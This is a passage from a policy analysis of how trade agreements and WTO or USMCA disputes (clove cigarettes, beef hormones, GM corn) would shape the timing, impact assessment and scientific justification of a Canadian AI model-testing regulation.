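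The United States proved none of the three points. It had offered the panel no evidence or argument on urgency. On adaptation, it argued that three extra months would have made no difference to Indonesian producers, who had still not changed their products 16 months after the law's enactment. The judges thought this suggested that producers needed more time. The United States also said that youth smoking was a serious problem and that Congress wanted to limit it as far as practicable. That explained the ban, but not why it could not wait another three months.

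The last finding, discrimination, caused most of the later trouble. The United States argued that banning menthol would leave millions of smokers with withdrawal symptoms and might create a black market. The Appellate Body replied that the addictive ingredient was nicotine, which smokers could still get from ordinary cigarettes. Exempting menthol therefore treated Indonesian products worse than similar American ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Tobacco Control Act's Ban of Clove Cigarettes and the WTO*, the difference in treatment did not stem from a legitimate regulatory distinction. The judges stressed that the United States could still ban clove cigarettes in a way consistent with the agreement. The panel had also rejected Indonesia's claim that the ban restricted trade more than necessary.

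The United States had until 24 July 2013 to comply by either banning menthol or allowing clove, according to *U.S. will comply with WTO decision by moving to ban menthol additives*, from the anti-smoking group ASH. It did neither, and pointed instead to steps it was taking on menthol. That August, Indonesia sought permission to retaliate. The matter had only gone to arbitrators, who were to decide how much retaliation was justified, when *WTO Favors Indonesia in Dispute with USA Over Clove Cigarette* (2013), from the Indonesian news agency ANTARA, described the result as a victory.

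In USTR's *U.S. Opening Statement* (2014), American lawyers said that no reasonable way of complying would weaken the health measure. A week later, in USTR's *Executive Summary of the Opening Statement of the United States of America* (2014), they argued that the United States had already complied, partly by completing a scientific review that justified treating menthol differently.

The two governments settled on 3 October 2014, before the arbitrators had ruled. In USTR's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the United States promised to give favourable consideration to lower tariffs on Indonesian vehicle wiring sets. It also agreed not to begin a WTO case over Indonesia's existing restrictions on mineral exports, and not to discriminate unjustifiably against Indonesian cigars in a pending tobacco rule. Indonesia withdrew its request to retaliate. A commentator at the Cato Institute, a libertarian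 think tank, wrote that Indonesia had dropped the case "in exchange for nothing". That seems a little harsh, since the promise on mineral exports could have been worth something to Indonesia, but the ban on clove cigarettes survived intact.

The procedural breaches had almost no consequences. The memorandum does not mention the missing notice or the short wait. By the time of the ruling, the six months had long passed, and a notice sent in 2012 would have been too late for anyone to comment on the 2009 bill. The ban remained in force throughout the dispute, which lasted more than four years.

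The case is a weaker guide to how a smaller country would behave, because Canada, for example, could not wait out the United States as easily as the United States could wait out Indonesia. Even so, the rulings suggest that a careful government should give early notice of any draft AI rule that counts as a technical regulation and, if it wants the rule to bind in less than six months, write down at the time why a longer wait would defeat the purpose.

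### A calendar for the example rule

Suppose Canada publishes the draft on 9 January 2027. The Government of Canada's *Policy on Regulatory Development* sets the ordinary comment period at 30 days. None of the treaties fixes how long officials should spend on the comments, though the CPTPP encourages governments to leave enough time. In the plastics case, about three and a half months passed between the end of the comment period and publication of the final rule, so the calendar allows four months. Canadian regulations ordinarily take effect on the day the government registers them, unless the text gives a later date.

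| Step | Canadian default | Example rule under Chapter 28 | Version that counts as a technical regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft published | 9 January 2027 | 9 January 2027 | 9 January 2027 |
| Comments close | 8 February (30 days) | 10 March (60 days) | 10 March (60 days) |
| Final rule, after four months | 8 June | 10 July | 10 July |
| Earliest date the rule can bind | 8 June 2027 | 10 July 2027 | 10 January 2028 |
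| Time added by the treaties | None | About one month | About seven months |

The treaties add about a month to the example rule as written, and that month is only recommended. The CPTPP's services chapter also calls for a reasonable time between publication and effect, but only to the extent possible, and it does not specify a length. The technical-regulation version takes a year from draft to binding rule, and nearly all of the extra time comes from the six-month interval.

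Both figures probably overstate the real delay. Canadian policy already sets a 70-day comment period for technical regulations that may significantly affect trade. That is the treaties' 60 days plus ten for Global Affairs Canada to notify the WTO and other trading partners. In 2012 the period was 75 days. The long comment period exists because of trade agreements, but Canada had followed it for years before the USMCA, so Chapter 28 did not lengthen it.

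Much the same applies to the treaty's six-month interval between publication and entry into force. The 2012 directive already required departments to leave businesses reasonable time to adjust in that period, and few governments would impose a new testing regime overnight. The plastics ban took effect about six months after publication. The EU, which set its own timetable for the AI Act, gave developers of general-purpose models a year between the Act's entry into force and their first duties. If Canada would have allowed four months on its own, the treaty delays the rule by two. It delays the rule by the full six only if the government would otherwise have put it into force immediately.

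A month's delay can still matter when a developer is about to release a new model. A model released on 20 June 2027, for example, would be covered under the Canadian default but not under the Chapter 28 calendar. Parliament could reduce the problem by applying the duties to models already on the market. Otherwise, a company could learn the timetable from the yearly list and release its model before the rule took effect.

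Requests for longer comment periods are the most likely source of extra delay. Both the USMCA and the CPTPP require a government to consider them, and companies can reasonably ask for more time because AI testing is complex. If Canada agreed to 90 days, the final rule would be delayed by another month, but ministers who wanted the rule quickly could decline.

### When a government can skip the queue

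All of these agreements have an exception for emergencies. Under a footnote to Article 28.9, circumstances are not "normal" if urgent problems of safety, health or environmental protection "arise or threaten to arise", or if publishing a draft would make the rule ineffective against the harm it addresses. A government might use this second ground if a draft would show companies which models to release before the deadline. The footnote gives these as examples, so other grounds, such as national security, could also qualify.

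Article 2.10 of the TBT Agreement lets a government adopt a technical regulation without prior notice in urgent cases, expressly including those involving national security. The government must then notify the WTO immediately, explain the urgency and accept comments. The CPTPP follows the same procedure. Urgency also removes the six-month interval between a regulation's publication and its entry into force.

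Canada's own test for emergencies looks stricter than the treaties'. The Treasury Board can exempt a proposal from normal steps where there is "serious and immediate risk" to health and safety, security, the environment or the economy, or in other exceptional circumstances. A problem that threatens to arise might satisfy the treaties without being immediate. The Government of Canada's *2024 Guide to Regulatory Development and RIAS Writing* explains that ministers on the Treasury Board approve exemptions from publishing a draft. The responsible department has to justify its request in writing. Ministers cannot grant an exemption where an act of Parliament requires publication, so drafters of an AI act should avoid including that requirement by habit.

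A specific AI hazard would probably qualify. Suppose security agencies discover that a model already on sale can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and the government orders developers to test for that ability and to report any attempted misuse within days. The danger is identifiable, officials have evidence of it, and waiting 60 days for comments would leave people exposed. A panel would be unlikely to object, provided Canada recorded its reasons and consulted afterwards.

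Adopting the whole example rule as an emergency measure would be much harder to defend. Canada could argue that models improve every few months, so a rule made on the ordinary timetable is always one generation behind. The treaties do cover problems that only threaten to arise, and Canada's directive says that a lack of full scientific certainty must not delay cost-effective measures against serious harm. But in the clove case the United States also had a serious problem and a worthy aim, and the Appellate Body still wanted to know why a longer wait would defeat that aim. The pace of AI development does not by itself answer that question. Canada would need more specific evidence, such as evidence that developers planned to release models with a named dangerous ability before the ordinary timetable ended. It would also struggle to call the matter urgent if it had spent two years drafting the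 rule.

It remains unsettled how close a threat must be, and how well a government must document it, to qualify for the urgency exception. The judges did not decide either question in the clove rulings because the United States never argued urgency, but they did make clear that the government relying on the exception has to prove that it applies.

For AI, governments may find it easier to justify a shorter wait by arguing that companies can adapt quickly. The United States failed with this argument about Indonesian producers because the producers had not adapted after 16 months. The largest AI developers already test their models for dangerous abilities before release, and those that signed the EU's code of practice have committed to do so. Canada could point to those tests as proof that three months was enough. Smaller developers that don't run such tests might have a fair complaint, which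 the government could address by giving them a later deadline.

Canada could also issue a short emergency regulation requiring incident reports and tests for one identified hazard, and take comments after adopting it, while the full rule follows the ordinary timetable. The emergency regulation would fill the gap while the full rule was pending, and officials could publish the incident reports as evidence for the permanent rule.

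## Impact assessments and the evidence behind a rule

Article 28.9 of the USMCA requires a government to publish its impact assessment along with a draft rule if it has made one, but nothing in Chapter 28 requires it to make one. In the text that Global Affairs Canada publishes, Article 28.11 provides only that each country "should encourage" assessments of regulations whose expected costs or effects exceed thresholds that the country sets itself. Canada could therefore adopt the example rule without an assessment and break no binding duty under that article.

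The firm wording applies to how countries assess rules. Each country "shall maintain procedures" that promote consideration of the need for a rule, the feasible alternatives, the benefits and costs of each option, and the grounds for choosing one. The alternatives include voluntary measures and not regulating at all. For the example rule, officials might compare mandatory testing with a voluntary code, testing only for companies that sell to the government, and waiting for American or European rules to address the problem. The article states that some costs and benefits are hard to express in numbers or money, and it does not require that the benefits exceed the costs.

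Trew, of the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, calls this "an absurd amount of work" and predicts that officials will find doing nothing attractive by comparison. But he acknowledges that the work was not new to Canadian departments.

Under Article 28.11, a country that makes no impact assessment has fewer obligations than one that makes a careless one. Skipping the assessment gains a government little, because Article 28.12 still requires it to explain its evidence and the major alternatives when it issues the final rule. Each country must also publish a yearly report that estimates, "to the extent feasible", the costs and benefits of its economically significant regulations. An AI safety rule could appear in that report each year with a dollar cost and no figure for its benefits.

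### What counts as good evidence

Under Article 28.5, governments "should" have guidance that encourages regulators to seek the best information they can reasonably obtain, use information that suits the context, and identify their sources and any significant assumptions. This provision is much weaker than the treaty duties to base food rules on science. A regulator can rely on expert judgement about a danger that nobody has measured, provided it is open about doing so.

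IATP fears that the phrase "reasonably obtainable" will limit what regulators ask for. Companies can mark their studies as confidential, and agencies then work with whatever the companies choose to submit. The worry is fair for AI, since developers hold most of the evidence about their own models. But if Parliament gave the industry department power to demand test results, those results would become reasonably obtainable.

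Canada might also ask a group of outside experts how likely a serious accident is. Article 28.10 obliges it to encourage a range of views in any such group and public notice of who the members are and where they work. The article exempts groups that advise on international affairs, including national security, and this exemption might cover some AI panels.

### Reviews and requests for repeal

Article 28.13 requires each government to have procedures for reviewing rules already in force and deciding whether to change or repeal them. It sets no interval between reviews. Officials "should consider, as appropriate" whether a rule has met its aims, whether circumstances have changed, whether they can remove unnecessary burdens, and whether differences from other countries' rules are hurting trade.

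Article 28.14 gives any interested person the right to suggest in writing that a regulator issue, change or repeal a rule. Possible grounds include that the rule has become more burdensome than necessary, relies on outdated information, or ignores "fundamental changes in technology". The last ground will nearly always be available for AI rules. Two years after adoption, a developer could argue, probably correctly, that the test methods in the example rule suit an earlier generation of models.

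IATP and Trew both see the article as an invitation to corporate lobbying. Companies will surely use it, but anyone can, including to request stricter rules. One of the listed grounds for a suggestion is that a regulation has become ineffective at protecting health, welfare or safety. A government must receive suggestions, but the article doesn't oblige it to reply or act. As with the right to comment, the main gain for companies is that a later government could not easily take this right away.

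### The softer CPTPP version

Article 25.5 of the CPTPP covers many of the same topics in weaker language. According to Global Affairs Canada, each country "should generally encourage" assessments for rules above a threshold it chooses. The assessments "should" cover the need for the rule, feasible alternatives and the reasons for the choice, but the article does not list the option of not regulating. Governments "should" review their rules at intervals they deem appropriate. The article has no equivalent of the USMCA's right to suggest repeal, and no panel can hear complaints about compliance with it.

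### Offices that check the assessments

Impact assessment has force in the United States because one office can hold up a rule over it. An agency sends its draft rule and supporting analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which passes them to other departments and questions the figures. OIRA then clears the rule or returns it, unless the agency withdraws it first. Major rules go through this review twice, before the agency proposes them and before it issues the final version. According to IATP, OIRA has demanded further cost-benefit analysis of rules that had already been through public comment.

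OIRA rarely returns a rule formally, because most of the bargaining happens during the review. In 2024, it accepted rules after changes in 486 of 554 reviews, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*.

Delay is the larger risk. A 1993 executive order gives OIRA 90 days per review, with one extension of up to 30 days, though an agency's head can ask for longer. ACUS, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, reported in *Improving the Timeliness of OIRA Regulatory Review* (2013) that reviews took an average of 50 days between 1994 and 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. About four dozen of the reviews that OIRA finished in 2013 had taken more than a year. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, complained in *ACUS's final statement on OIRA Is weak tea* that a proposed rule on silica, a dust that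 causes lung disease, had waited over two and a half years.

Agency officials told ACUS that the slowdown came mainly from causes other than weak analysis, including White House reluctance to issue costly or controversial rules in an election year, slower consultation among departments, and OIRA's reluctance to send rules back with a letter. Some also pointed to a shrinking staff. An assessment gives reviewers a respectable reason to hold a rule that the White House does not yet want to issue.

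Reviews have become shorter since then. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), a yearly survey from a think tank that campaigns against regulation, reports an average of 137 days for 2013 as a whole, 81 for 2024 and 78 for 2025. At the 2025 average, two reviews would take about five months, far more than the one month that Chapter 28's comment period added to the calendar for the example rule. Reviews of economically significant rules averaged only 40 days in 2025, but that year may be a poor guide to a new safety rule, because agencies took 646 deregulatory actions and issued five significant new regulations in fiscal 2025 (OIRA, *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025*).

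Nuclear power is a closer parallel to AI, because regulators there also worry about rare and severe accidents. Independent agencies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were exempt from OIRA review until a presidential order in 2025, as the Office of Management and Budget's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explains. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance puts the average review of the commission's rules at 70 days in its *OIRA Tracker Fact Sheet* (2026), but says the review of a proposed framework for fusion machines took 211 days.

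Repeals now move through review faster than new rules. In an October 2025 memo, OIRA's acting head cut the maximum review time to 28 days for deregulatory actions with a factual record and 14 days for repeals of rules that an agency considers plainly unlawful. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* reports that the memo also encouraged agencies to justify repeals with legal arguments instead of impact analyses. Because Chapter 28 only recommends assessments, Canada and Mexico would struggle to challenge that part of the policy.

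The treaty does not require Canada to give a central reviewer OIRA's powers. In Article 28.3, the governments state only that they "intend to maintain" central reviewers, although IATP and Trew both write as if Chapter 28 obliged Canada to keep one. Article 28.4 does require each government to have some internal process of consultation and review. That process must pursue several aims, including compliance with trade obligations and avoiding unnecessary restrictions on competition. Officials must therefore consider trade objections to the example rule before any foreign government raises one. But the article does not give the reviewers a veto, and Canada can set them a short deadline.

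### Costing an accident that has never happened

Impact assessment works best when officials can count past harms. A road-safety agency knows roughly how many people die in crashes each year and can estimate how many lives a new type of brake would save. The example rule aims to prevent harms such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the sabotage of a power grid, which have no accident record.

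Sunstein (2016), a legal scholar who ran OIRA in President Obama's first term, distinguishes risk, where officials can assign probabilities to outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can name the outcomes but not the probabilities. Catastrophic AI accidents largely fall under uncertainty. The Center for Progressive Reform calls such cases a major blind spot of cost-benefit analysis.

When a rule's benefits are hard to estimate, officials can use break-even analysis to work out how large the benefits would have to be to justify the cost. Sunstein recommends the method for harms that are hard to measure, and US government guidance calls for agencies to use it when important benefits have no price.

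Suppose the example rule costs companies and the government $200 million a year, and the accident it guards against would cost $500 billion. The rule lowers the chance of that accident in any given year by some unknown amount. Its yearly benefit is that reduction multiplied by $500 billion, so it breaks even when:

reduction in yearly chance = $200 million ÷ $500 billion = 0.0004

The rule is worth its cost if it cuts the yearly chance by more than 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500, even if it achieves nothing else.

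The required reduction of 1 in 2,500 is easier to achieve when the accident is more likely without the rule. If that likelihood is 1 in 100 a year, the rule has to remove only 4 percent of the risk. At 1 in 1,000, it has to remove 40 percent. At 1 in 10,000, even a rule that prevented every such accident would fail the test, because its benefit would average only $50 million a year.

The threshold also moves with the other assumptions:

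| Assumption | Yearly cost | Loss from the accident | Cut in yearly chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $200 million | $500 billion | 1 in 2,500 |
| Developers already run most of the tests | $50 million | $500 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Later releases cost users another $800 million a year | $1 billion | $500 billion | 1 in 500 |
| A smaller accident | $200 million | $50 billion | 1 in 250 |
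| A larger accident | $200 million | $5 trillion | 1 in 25,000 |
| Canada counts only its own losses, 2 percent of the total | $200 million | $10 billion | 1 in 50 |

Developers are best placed to contest the cost figures, because they know what testing costs and regulators mostly do not. A company that already tests its models can truthfully claim that the rule would add little safety, but that weakens any claim that the rule would be expensive, since it would add little cost too. Canada should therefore adjust its estimates of cost and safety benefit together.

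The last row may matter most for a country of Canada's size. An accident involving a widely used model would harm people in many countries, and a government that counts only harm at home will find most safety rules too expensive. To be consistent, that government would also have to leave out the costs to American developers, which are most of the costs here. The United States would probably object to that, and Chapter 28 does not settle whose costs and benefits count.

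Foreign companies can dispute these figures in their comments on the draft, and their governments can raise the same objections. But Article 28.11 gives those governments little basis for a panel complaint, because it covers a country's procedures, not the accuracy of its estimates.

The legal scholar Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad*, doubts that break-even analysis deserves the weight Sunstein gives it. He argues that officials turn to it because they cannot estimate a danger, so they may be no better at judging whether the danger is above or below a threshold. Optimism and groupthink lead agencies to dismiss disasters that have not happened yet. His examples include the failure to foresee that terrorists would use airliners as weapons. Reviewers at OIRA may have the same biases, particularly because much of their work is restraining other agencies.

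Farber also warns against asking only whether a harm is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point. Suppose officials think the example rule has a 90 percent chance of cutting the yearly risk by 1 in 10,000, far below the threshold, and a 10 percent chance of cutting it by 1 in 100. The rule will probably not prove worth its cost, but its average benefit is about $545 million a year, well over twice its cost, and nearly all of that comes from the unlikely case. An official who reported only the most likely outcome would reject a rule that is worthwhile on these numbers.

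The method also cannot show that testing would reduce the danger. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) makes a similar point about rules on bomb-making chemicals, observing that none of the standard techniques inherently addresses the link between a regulation and the benefits officials expect from it. For the example rule, that link depends on whether tests detect dangerous abilities and whether companies act on the results.

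### How the EU assessed its AI rules

The EU is not a party to the USMCA or the CPTPP, but its AI Act is the best-documented case of officials assessing AI rules. In November 2020, the European Commission submitted a draft assessment to its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal body that checks such documents. The Board gave a negative opinion, objecting that the draft did not properly explain the options, the list of high-risk systems or the choice of four prohibited practices, and that the costs to regulated companies were unclear. The Board approved a revised draft about three months later, in March 2021. Both opinions appear in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021).

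Even then the Board complained that the Commission had not clearly justified its cost figures or given their sources. The tables attached to the opinion put the one-off cost of meeting the main requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 per application and listed the benefit of fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights as "Not quantifiable".

The European Commission compared five options, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI. It chose mandatory requirements for high-risk uses, which it expected to make up 5 to 15 percent of applications, and voluntary codes for the rest. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated total compliance costs of €100 million to €500 million by 2025.

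Because there was no figure for the benefits, the public argument was mostly about costs. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), published by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, drew on the Commission's own material and estimated a cost of more than €10 billion a year by 2025, at least twenty times the official estimate. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that the think tank's figures were "largely overstated". The researchers who had prepared the Commission's cost study replied through CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank, that the main costs applied only to high-risk systems, and that only companies that did not already meet any of the requirements would face them in full.

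The Commission's own estimate also had weaknesses. Haataja and Bryson (2021) pointed out in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act* that it left out some categories of cost that its supporting study included. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, questioned the assumption that a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk, since the sectors on the list made up as much as 35 percent of the European economy. That figure probably exaggerates the Act's reach, because it measures the size of whole sectors, not how many of their AI systems would count as high-risk.

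Lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models during later negotiations, so the 2021 estimates do not cover the part of the Act that most resembles the example rule.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Act and postpone its rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as August 2028 for some products. It made no separate impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, notes that the Commission's guidelines call for an assessment whenever it has a choice between policy options.

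The Commission estimated that the amendments would save up to €429.5 million a year. More than half would come from dropping companies' duty to ensure their staff understand AI, and between €68 million and €204 million from starting the high-risk rules later. It also conceded that some compliance costs could be higher than it had estimated in 2021. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) said the amendments would preserve the same standard of protection for fundamental rights. But the Commission had never estimated the Act's safety benefits in euros, so it had no figure to compare with the savings from postponing them. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* called the estimates for the wider package "overly simplistic and one-sided".

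### Does assessment favour inaction?

IATP argues that cost-benefit studies undervalue health and environmental harm and overstate industry's compliance costs, and so bias decisions towards doing nothing. In its main example, the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, and a federal court overturned most of the ban two years later because the agency had not adequately justified it. By IATP's count, the agency used the same power against an existing chemical only once in the following quarter-century.

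The asbestos ruling rested on an American statute that required the agency to choose the least burdensome adequate measure, and Congress removed that requirement in 2016. Chapter 28 contains no such test for domestic courts to apply. IATP also worries about laws that forbid regulators from considering cost, as the US Clean Air Act does for its main air-quality standards. But Article 28.2 lets each country carry out the chapter within its own legal system, so Parliament could still direct officials to set AI safety requirements without regard to cost.

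The European experience supports part of IATP's criticism. When officials can put a monetary value on a rule's costs but not its benefits, weakening the rule appears to save money at no loss. The European evidence does not support the claim that costs are inflated, at least in official estimates, since the Commission now thinks some of its figures were too low.

Sunstein argues that impact assessment makes officials look at likely consequences instead of relying on anecdotes or yielding to powerful private groups. The AI Act partly supports his view. The Board's rejection forced the Commission to explain choices it had left vague, which delayed the process by about three months. The EU still adopted the law, even though nobody could quantify its main benefit.

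Break-even analysis can also expose a weak rule. Suppose Canada dropped the testing duty and only asked developers to file a yearly safety statement, at a cost of $20 million. The threshold would fall to 1 in 25,000, but a statement that changed no company's behaviour would not reduce the risk at all. The full rule costs ten times as much but would be the better choice if its tests led companies to fix or withhold even a few dangerous models.

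The same reasoning applies when a developer asks for repeal under Article 28.14. The developer may well point out that the rule has been in force for five years without a catastrophe. But if the yearly chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 without the rule, five years without one were 99.5 percent likely anyway. A rule that removed 40 percent of the danger would raise that to 99.7 percent, so the clean record is almost no evidence of whether the rule works. Officials would learn more from the test results and incident reports that the rule produces, such as how often a test found a dangerous ability before release and what the company then did.

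## Food safety: when a treaty requires scientific proof of risk

Under Chapter 28, a regulator who writes a thin impact assessment risks awkward comments and little else. Governments accepted a much stricter duty for food. Under the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (1994), usually called the SPS Agreement, a government that restricts a food, plant or animal on health grounds must have a scientific basis for doing so, and it can lose a trade case if it has none. ("Sanitary" refers to human and animal health, "phytosanitary" to plant health.)

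No treaty requires governments to prove a risk scientifically before they regulate AI. But the food disputes of the past thirty years concern how far a government may go to guard against a danger before scientists agree about it, and AI regulators face the same problem.

### The duty to assess the risk

Article 5.1 of the SPS Agreement requires governments to base their measures on a risk assessment, "as appropriate to the circumstances", and Article 2.2 bars them from maintaining a measure without sufficient scientific evidence. The agreement defines risk assessment differently for two kinds of danger. For pests and diseases, officials must evaluate how likely the pest or disease is to arrive and spread, and what damage it would do. For additives, toxins and other contaminants in food, they need only evaluate the "potential for adverse effects" on health.

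Each government still decides how much risk it will tolerate. The easiest course is to follow an international standard, such as one from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations body for food standards, because the treaty presumes that conforming measures are lawful. The duty to assess risk therefore mainly affects governments that want to be stricter than the standard or to act where none exists.

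Article 5.7 lets a government take provisional precautions based on the information it has when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but the government must look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. WTO judges have read this exception narrowly. Evidence is insufficient when officials cannot use it to carry out an adequate risk assessment, so disagreement among scientists is not enough by itself.

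Chapter 9 of the USMCA, as published by Global Affairs Canada, repeats and extends these duties. A government that acts provisionally must complete its risk assessment once it has the information it needs. Each government must document its assessments and let people in the other two countries comment on them. Except in emergencies, it may not halt imports it already allows merely because it is reviewing its rules.

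A government must also consider taking no measure if that would achieve its chosen level of protection. IATP calls this the "do nothing to harm trade" clause. The nickname overstates the requirement, since a government that wants more protection than inaction provides can reject that option. A Canadian official quoted on openparliament.ca defended the chapter, saying it keeps each country's right to protect health while requiring measures to be science-based.

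The CPTPP's version of the science requirement calls for "documented and objective scientific evidence that is rationally related to the measures", according to Global Affairs Canada. The requirement is enforceable, unlike the agreement's chapter on rule-making. Under the text published by the World Trade Institute, a member can face a dispute panel over it once the agreement has been in force for that member for two years, and panels should take advice from scientific experts.

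### The beef hormones dispute

American ranchers have given cattle growth hormones since the 1950s because treated animals gain more weight on less feed. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* estimates that about two-thirds of all American cattle, and 90 percent of those on feedlots, receive them. US regulators maintain that the hormones in this beef have no physiological significance for people. Europeans were more suspicious, partly because of reports in the 1970s that French veal producers had illegally used a synthetic hormone and that Italian adolescents had developed hormonal irregularities.

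The EU began restricting hormones in 1981 and later banned both their use to promote growth and imports of meat from treated animals. The United States invoked an older trade code in 1986–87 and threatened tariffs, which delayed the full ban until 1 January 1989. No treaty then required a risk assessment, so the tariff threat probably contributed more to the delay than any legal duty did. Once the ban took effect, the United States put 100 percent duties on $93 million of European goods and kept them until 1996.

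The SPS Agreement came into force in January 1995 and gave the United States a much stronger legal argument against the European ban on hormone-treated beef, which was already six years old. The agreement covers measures that governments maintain as well as those they adopt. If a future treaty copied that wording for AI, it would also apply to AI rules that were lawful when governments made them.

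The United States and Canada both challenged the EU's ban, and in 1997 a WTO panel found three breaches. In January 1998 the Appellate Body reversed two of these findings, including the finding that the ban amounted to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. But it upheld the most important one, that the EU had not based its ban on a risk assessment.

The judges allowed regulators more latitude than the panel had. Governments did not have to quantify the risk, and they could rely on respected scientists who held a minority view. They could also consider how farmers might misuse hormones in practice. But the EU's evidence fell short because its studies dealt with the cancer risk of hormones in general, not of residues in meat from treated cattle. The EU had also raised the danger of misuse without assessing it. It relied as well on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments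 may act before they have full proof of harm. The judges said this principle did not override the duty to assess risk, but was reflected in the exception for provisional measures, which the EU had chosen not to invoke.

Some scholars think the WTO has left too little room for considerations other than science. *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* disagrees, and calls the Appellate Body's approach to these disputes "rather sensitive". That seems a fair description of the reasoning in the hormones case, although the European Communities still lost.

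The EU missed its 13 May 1999 deadline to comply. Arbitrators estimated the harm to American exports at $116.8 million a year, according to USTR's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*, and in July the United States imposed 100 percent duties on European products with that annual trade value. The duties did not end the ban. At a U.S. Senate hearing soon afterwards, a speaker complained that some of the goods subject to the duties were still entering the United States.

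The EU meanwhile commissioned new studies. In 2003 it made the ban on one hormone, estradiol-17β, permanent and relabelled the ban on the other five as provisional. It then challenged the United States for keeping the duties. In October 2008 the Appellate Body held that the United States could keep them for the time being, but it could not complete its analysis of the revised ban, which disappointed the American and Canadian delegates (WTO 2008). It also held, in regulators' favour, that evidence which once supported an international standard can become insufficient if new research calls it into question.

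Neither side could win outright, so the EU and the United States made a deal in May 2009. The EU opened a duty-free quota for beef raised without the hormones, and the United States dropped most of its extra duties and agreed to suspend the rest later. The EU settled with Canada in 2011, according to the Oireachtas (2017), the Irish parliament. American ranchers then complained that Australia, Uruguay and Argentina were filling the 45,000-tonne quota, and in December 2016 the US Trade Representative took steps to reinstate the duties. In 2019, a further agreement reserved most of the quota for American beef, as reported in EUbusiness' *EU, United States sign agreement on imports of hormone-free beef*.

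The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef throughout the dispute. In return, it faced two rounds of duties on a limited list of its exports, lasting about seventeen years in all, and then gave another kind of beef better access to its market. An economy the size of the EU's can absorb retaliation of $116.8 million a year without much difficulty, but a smaller country with one dominant trading partner is in a weaker position.

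### Mexico's restrictions on genetically modified corn

Mexico sells most of its exports to the United States and buys a great deal of American corn. In December 2020 President López Obrador decreed that Mexico would phase out the weedkiller glyphosate and genetically modified corn for human consumption by January 2024. A second decree replaced the first on 13 February 2023. It banned the corn immediately in dough and tortillas, which Mexicans eat daily, and called for its gradual replacement in animal feed and industrial food ingredients, without setting a date. The government cited risks to health, biodiversity and the traditions of peasant communities.

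The United States requested a USMCA panel in August 2023. Canada, which also exports genetically modified crops, joined as a third party. The panel ruled against Mexico on 20 December 2024.

Mexico argued that it had chosen a zero-risk level of protection because its people eat so much corn. The panel accepted that a country may aim for zero risk, but held that it must still base its measures on an appropriate risk assessment. Because the decree did not follow international standards, the panel thought meeting this requirement took "some rigor".

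Mexico offered a database of scientific material, but the panel found that it contained no analysis of that material. It did not name the experts who had compiled it, identify the hazards in the corn, or estimate how far people were exposed to them. It also did not address the assessments Mexico's own regulators had made when they approved genetically modified corn under earlier biosafety rules. CBAN (2024), a Canadian campaign network critical of genetic engineering, reproduces the panel's conclusion that the measures were not based on relevant international standards or on an adequate assessment.

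The panel found further breaches largely because Mexico had not written a risk assessment. Without one, the panel reasoned, Mexico could not show that its measures rested on scientific principles, went no further than necessary or restricted trade no more than required. The panel therefore did not have to decide whether the corn was safe. Its reasoning gives the assessment far more weight than the treaty's wording suggests, and is open to criticism because the text of those three duties does not mention risk assessment.

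Mexico had set no timetable for its plan to replace the corn in animal feed and had not begun to carry it out, but the panel held that the plan already counted as a measure because it sent "a powerful signal to the market". WTO judges had generally looked for a measure that a government applied. Mexico imported record amounts of American corn in both 2023 and 2024.

If Mexico had refused to comply, the United States could have suspended trade benefits "of equivalent effect", a phrase quoted in the Wilson Center's *United States Awaits USMCA Dispute Panel Report*. With imports at a record, lawyers might have struggled to show that this was a large sum. Mexico complied anyway, and in February 2025 it declared the decree's contested corn provisions to be without effect. By then President Trump had threatened Mexico with general tariffs, so the ruling alone can't explain how quickly it complied.

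In March 2025 Mexico amended its constitution to describe corn as an element of national identity and to require that farmers grow it free of genetic modification by techniques such as gene transfer between species. Other uses of modified corn must be evaluated for threats to biosafety, health and the country's biocultural heritage. The amendment restricts planting in Mexico, whereas the American complaint concerned restrictions on sale and use that affected imported grain. Mexico thus kept the part of its policy that mattered least to American exporters, and a later president cannot easily repeal it. The required evaluations could cause another dispute if Mexico used them to block imports, but they would supply the kind of risk assessment that the decree lacked.

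### Delay as a breach: the EU's biotech approvals

In the hormone and corn cases, governments could not justify decisions they had made, but the EU lost another dispute because it had failed to decide. From 1999 to 2003 it approved no new genetically modified crops or foods, after several member states announced that they would block approvals until stricter laws were in place. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003.

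The SPS Agreement requires governments to complete their approval procedures "without undue delay". In 2006 the panel found that the EU had in practice imposed a moratorium on approvals, which unduly delayed its decisions. The EU argued that caution was reasonable because the science was evolving. The panel answered that a government in doubt could refuse a product, approve it with conditions or take a provisional measure, but could not simply put off the decision. The panel did not rule on whether the products were safe.

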